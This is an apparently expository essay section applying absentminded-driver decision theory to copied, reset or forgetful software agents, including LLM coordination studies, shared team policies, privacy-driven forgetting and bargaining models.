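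These participants made only one choice on the road, and it did not affect which exit they had reached, so they were not absentminded in the driver's sense. The risky asset was worth 2 on average in the planning stage as well, unless participants could learn something from the signs. Choosing the safe asset at that stage therefore reflected caution or the wording of the question. In the first three pilot studies, Salaghe and colleagues asked people which asset they planned to choose, and many did not pick the safe one. When the researchers then asked which asset they *should* plan to choose, more people picked the safe one.

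## Software agents that are copied, reset or made to forget

Experimenters have to overload people's memories to make them even roughly absentminded. A programmer can get the same result with a program by starting it twice, or by resetting it to its saved state after one run and running it again. If the second run receives exactly the same input as the first, the program cannot determine which run it is in.

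### When copies count as one absentminded agent

The theory of the absent-minded driver applies to copies of a program if they have no label to tell them apart, follow the same rule, receive the same input, share one goal and draw their random numbers independently. All their choices belong to one information set because the copies share a rule and an input. Since they also share a goal, every choice can be judged by a single payoff, as in Isbell's organization of many agents. The rule is a behavioral strategy because the draws are independent.

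A label is any part of the input that differs between copies, such as a process number or the time on a clock. If a program runs several times in a row, a step counter is also a label, like the move count that players have in the games of Carminati and colleagues.

Copies that all act at the same moment can be modeled in the same way as the absent-minded driver, even though the driver reaches intersections one after another. A game tree records what an agent knows at each point, and its order need not match the order of events in time. One can draw any copy's choice at the start of the tree, another copy's choice after each of the first's options, and so on. No copy sees what another has chosen, so all these points belong to one information set, and every path passes through it once for each copy.

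### Ten copies and ten tasks

Suppose ten copies each pick one of ten tasks, and the payoff is the number of different tasks they cover. A fixed rule sends every copy to the same task, so they cover 1. If each copy instead picks at random, with equal probabilities, any given task remains untouched with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The copies then cover

10 · (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.51

tasks on average. No other rule does better, because extra probability on a task brings less and less additional coverage. If the copies have different labels, each can take the task with its own number, and they cover all ten.

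A coin toss that every copy sees does not separate them, since they all respond to it in the same way. Labels that only sort the copies into groups help a little, because each group can then have its own tasks and pick among them at random:

| What the copies can use | Tasks covered on average |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule | 1 |
| A fixed rule and one coin toss that all of them see | 1 |
| Independent draws | 6.51 |
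| Independent draws, with labels for two groups of five | 6.72 |
| Independent draws, with labels for five pairs | 7.5 |
| Ten different labels | 10 |

The rival ways of reasoning about the driver's choice at an intersection all lead to the same rule here. Every path includes exactly ten choices, so thirders and halvers both give each position a probability of 1/10. They can disagree only if the number of copies that run can vary. For a causal reasoner who expects the other nine copies to pick at random, each task has the same chance of not being picked by any of them, about 39%, so there is no reason to change the rule.

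Copies that can send each other one message can use randomness to label themselves. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a random bit string and shares it, and the agents then divide the roles by the order of the strings. If each of ten copies draws a number from 1 to 1,000, all the numbers differ about 96% of the time. Without randomness, identical agents that receive the same observations provably miss the best payoff in games that require them to act differently.

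### What breaks the fit

If copies have different goals, they no longer face one decision problem. When one copy of a program bargains for a buyer and another for the seller, both follow the same rule, but no single plan is best for both, so they have to be analysed as players in a game.

The model also fits poorly when agents' random draws depend on each other. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a resource of limited capacity. They can all safely use the same random rule if their draws are independent, but similar reasoning about the same history makes them act together and overload the resource. For example, if 100 agents each use the resource half the time and their draws are independent, between 40 and 60 of them use it at once about 96% of the time. If their draws always match, the average is still 50, but the number is always 0 or 100.

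Different inputs split one information set into several, but this helps only if the rule uses the inputs well. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two players try to choose the same lever out of five, but each sees the levers numbered differently. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that exactly one player should move to the other's lever. It proposed that both start on their own number 1, then move only if they see the other player on a higher-numbered lever than their own. Unless they match on the first turn, each sees the other on a higher number, so they swap levers. Each then sees the other on number 1, so both stay where they are and never match.

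Language models often fail when they have to act differently from one another. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to do well when they must make the same choice, because both pick the obvious one, but they also tend to make the same choice when they must differ. *Theory of Scene* (2026) tested agents that had to choose different targets. At temperature 0, the setting at which a model gives its most likely output, they never completed the task, even when they had the roles of leader and follower. More random output led them to choose different targets on some steps, but it made them worse at tasks where they had to choose the same one. Predicting its partner's choice doesn't help an agent much either, because the agent is in effect repeating its own reasoning.

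A single model without a record of its past actions has the same difficulty. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, had models play Battleship without a record of their own shots. Claude Opus, which behaved almost deterministically, averaged only 2.8 different cells and 0.38 hits per game. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was more erratic and averaged 16.5 cells and 2.6 hits. With a record, Opus averaged 6.75 hits and Llama 2.75. Kwon calls the comparison suggestive because there were only eight boards per condition and the models differ in much besides randomness. Still, the result is what one would expect if a nearly fixed rule meets the same input repeatedly.

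Copies that start out identical can also become distinguishable. *LoopBench* (2025) places agents in a ring, where each must choose one of two colours and avoid its neighbours' colours. Deterministic greedy rules provably fail on symmetric rings, because agents that start alike all switch together. But if the agents choose randomly and independently, their histories may differ once they see the results, so the theory of identical copies covers the first round but not necessarily the later ones.

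### Teams that share one policy

Programmers often train a single policy for a whole team of robots or software agents. Members that observe different things can act differently, but in the same situation they all follow the same probabilities. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) prove that if a team with a common payoff cannot gain from any small change made by all its interchangeable members together, then no member can gain by changing its own policy alone, however large the change.

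The argument closely resembles the proof that the driver's best plan is action-optimal, with members in place of visits. If one member alone could gain by switching to another action, the team could gain by having every member take that action with very slightly higher probability, because this change would be far more likely to alter one member's action than several.

Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best policy the taxis can share is for each to toss a fair coin, which yields 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing its policy alone, because the other still chooses each group with equal probability. Training that adjusts only one member of such a team therefore cannot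 raise the team's payoff.

However, a common policy can be an equilibrium without being the best one. If both groups are large and need both taxis, the payoff is 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing fair coins is again an equilibrium, but it now gives the lowest payoff of any common policy.

Agents that share a policy sometimes do better without randomizing. In another example, ten robots get a payoff of 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and otherwise c, exactly one chooses b only 39% of the time, so they do better by all choosing a.

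A team's randomized policy can be unstable when several members change their probabilities at once. If one taxi chooses home with probability 60% and the other chooses work with probability 60%, the average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally best common policy is stable against such small joint changes only if it is deterministic. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best policy they found was random, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases. Unlabelled copies cannot make such a change, because each would have to know which destination to favour. This instability matters more when different owners can modify their own taxis.

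### Showing the rule in the diagram

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) uses diagrams that show when an agent draws its random numbers, which a game tree does not show. An *influence diagram* has a node for each decision, chance event and payoff, with arrows for what affects what and for what an agent knows. The paper adds a node for the rule behind each decision, and an arrow from a rule to a decision stands for an independent random draw.

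A diagram of an agent that forgets an earlier choice but knows which choice it now faces has a separate rule node for each choice. A diagram of an absentminded agent has one rule node with arrows to two or more decisions. Without the rule nodes, the two diagrams can look identical. A mixed strategy adds another node at the start for its single random draw.

A team of programs can choose one random seed before its members separate, have each member choose a new seed at every decision, or do both. Fox and colleagues point out that an agent is absentminded if it has no clock or memory and its rule depends only on the present state of its surroundings. Such rules are common in machine learning, and an agent that uses one follows the same probabilities each time it returns to a state.

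### Forgetting to protect other people

Some agents are designed to forget. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a medical program that looks for suitable blood donors. People may not want to reveal their HIV status or medical history unless the program deletes its information about anyone it rejects. European data protection law includes a "right to be forgotten" for related reasons.

The search problems in the benchmark model an agent that forgets some of its own actions. Candidates form a network, and the suitable ones belong to connected groups that the agent has to find. In each round, the agent picks a candidate. If the candidate is suitable, the agent remembers this and can look nearby. Otherwise, it forgets the pick and may choose the same person again. Tests that an agent cannot tell from real use have the same structure.

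This privacy makes the program less likely to find a donor. Suppose one of ten candidates is suitable, each is equally likely to be the one, and the program has ten picks. With a full memory, it always finds the donor. If it forgets every unsuitable candidate, independent random picks succeed about 65% of the time, while a fixed rule succeeds 10% of the time because it picks the same person every time.

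A step counter would let the program check the list in order and find the donor every time. But anyone who knew the order could read the counter and infer that the people already checked were unsuitable, except any the program had recorded as suitable. To protect their privacy, the program has to delete its place in the list as well as their medical details.

### Forgetting to make a deal possible

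The economist Kenneth Arrow observed that information is hard to sell because a buyer wants to inspect an invention before paying, but has no reason to pay once he has seen it. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, model an inventor who therefore reveals nothing. They propose that the inventor and the investor send software agents to negotiate inside sealed hardware that outsiders cannot read. The hardware releases the invention and the payment if the agents agree, and deletes the session if they don't.

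Suppose the invention is worth 1 with the investor's help and 0.4 without it. In the model, the agents split the gain of 0.6 equally, so the inventor gets 0.7 and the investor 0.3. The investor's agent is forgetful but not absentminded, because it takes part in one negotiation and knows it is doing so. It has no need to randomize, and its forgetting is useful because the inventor can count on it.

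Because the hardware may not be perfectly secure, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among several providers, who face a penalty if caught colluding. If each participant in a theft has a 50% chance of exposing it, then by their formula one provider can protect an invention worth up to the penalty, and three can protect one worth 21 times as much if stealing it requires all three to collude. If the invention is worth more than the limit, the inventor reveals only part of it.

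An inventor's agent also has to recognize when it is in a safe place. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models as sellers and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described an ordinary setting and 0.45 when it described a sealed one. When a tool then reported that a security check had failed, all ten models revealed less, and the average fell to 0.09. When the tool reported that the check had passed, seven revealed more and three revealed less, for an average of 0.47. The sealed setting and the checks were fictitious, so the models that revealed more after a passed check were acting on a false report.

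### When forgetting is a bargaining advantage

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) defines a general technology for choosing to forget. A player can use it once, publicly, and from then on can't distinguish certain histories. The player can't recover the lost information but remembers using the technology. The paper applies this definition to a series of examples and does not prove a general theorem about when forgetting is beneficial.

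One example, which they credit to Wei Dai, has a seller who meets the same customer on two days. The customer wants one item each day and values it at the same amount both times, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A seller with a memory charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, the seller charges 0.6 on the second day, and otherwise 0.3 again. The customer foresees this, so only customers with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. The seller's average revenue is

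0.4 · (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.45.

A seller who forgets the customer charges 0.5 each day and sells half the time, earning an average of 0.5 over the two days. A seller who remembers could earn just as much by committing to a price of 0.5 on both days. Forgetting replaces that commitment because it removes the information that would tempt the seller to change the price. However, the customer has to believe that the seller forgets. Schlegel and Sun note that a program might keep a hidden copy of what it claims to have deleted, so they too suggest sealed hardware.

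In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, Wittbrodt (2026) analyses a bargainer who does not know how many rounds remain. In each round, a proposer offers one of two deals, and each side prefers a different one. If they reach no agreement by the deadline, both get nothing. A respondent with perfect recall would accept either deal in the last round, so the proposer immediately gets the deal she prefers. An absentminded respondent doesn't know when it is the last round, and may refuse the offer.

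Wittbrodt proves that sufficiently patient players have three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, they immediately agree on the proposer's favourite deal, and in the second, on the respondent's. In the third, the proposer offers her own favourite in every round until the last, when she sometimes offers the respondent's favourite instead. The respondent accepts the proposer's favourite with the same fixed probability each time. Suppose there are two rounds, delay costs nothing, and each side gets 2 from its own favourite and 1 from the other's. In the third kind of equilibrium, the respondent then accepts the proposer's favourite half the time, and the proposer offers the respondent's favourite half the time in the last round. They agree in the first round with probability 1/2, in the second with probability 3/8, and never with probability 1/8. The respondent averages 1.125 and the proposer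 1.5, compared with 1 and 2 if they immediately agree on the proposer's favourite.

In these equilibria, the respondent judges each choice as Aumann and colleagues recommend, holding his behaviour in other rounds fixed. Wittbrodt proves that the respondent would behave the same way if he committed in advance to one acceptance probability for every round. The behaviour therefore does not require a bad memory. A negotiating program that applies one rule to every offer would behave the same way, as would a committee with a standing mandate, even if its members knew which round it was.

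The advantage depends on how finely the proposer can adjust her offers. Wittbrodt studies two players who divide a sum of money over two rounds and would rather settle sooner, and finds that if the proposer's offers depend only on the round, she can keep everything and the respondent accepts at once. If her offers can also depend on past offers, delay returns only when the players lose nothing by waiting.
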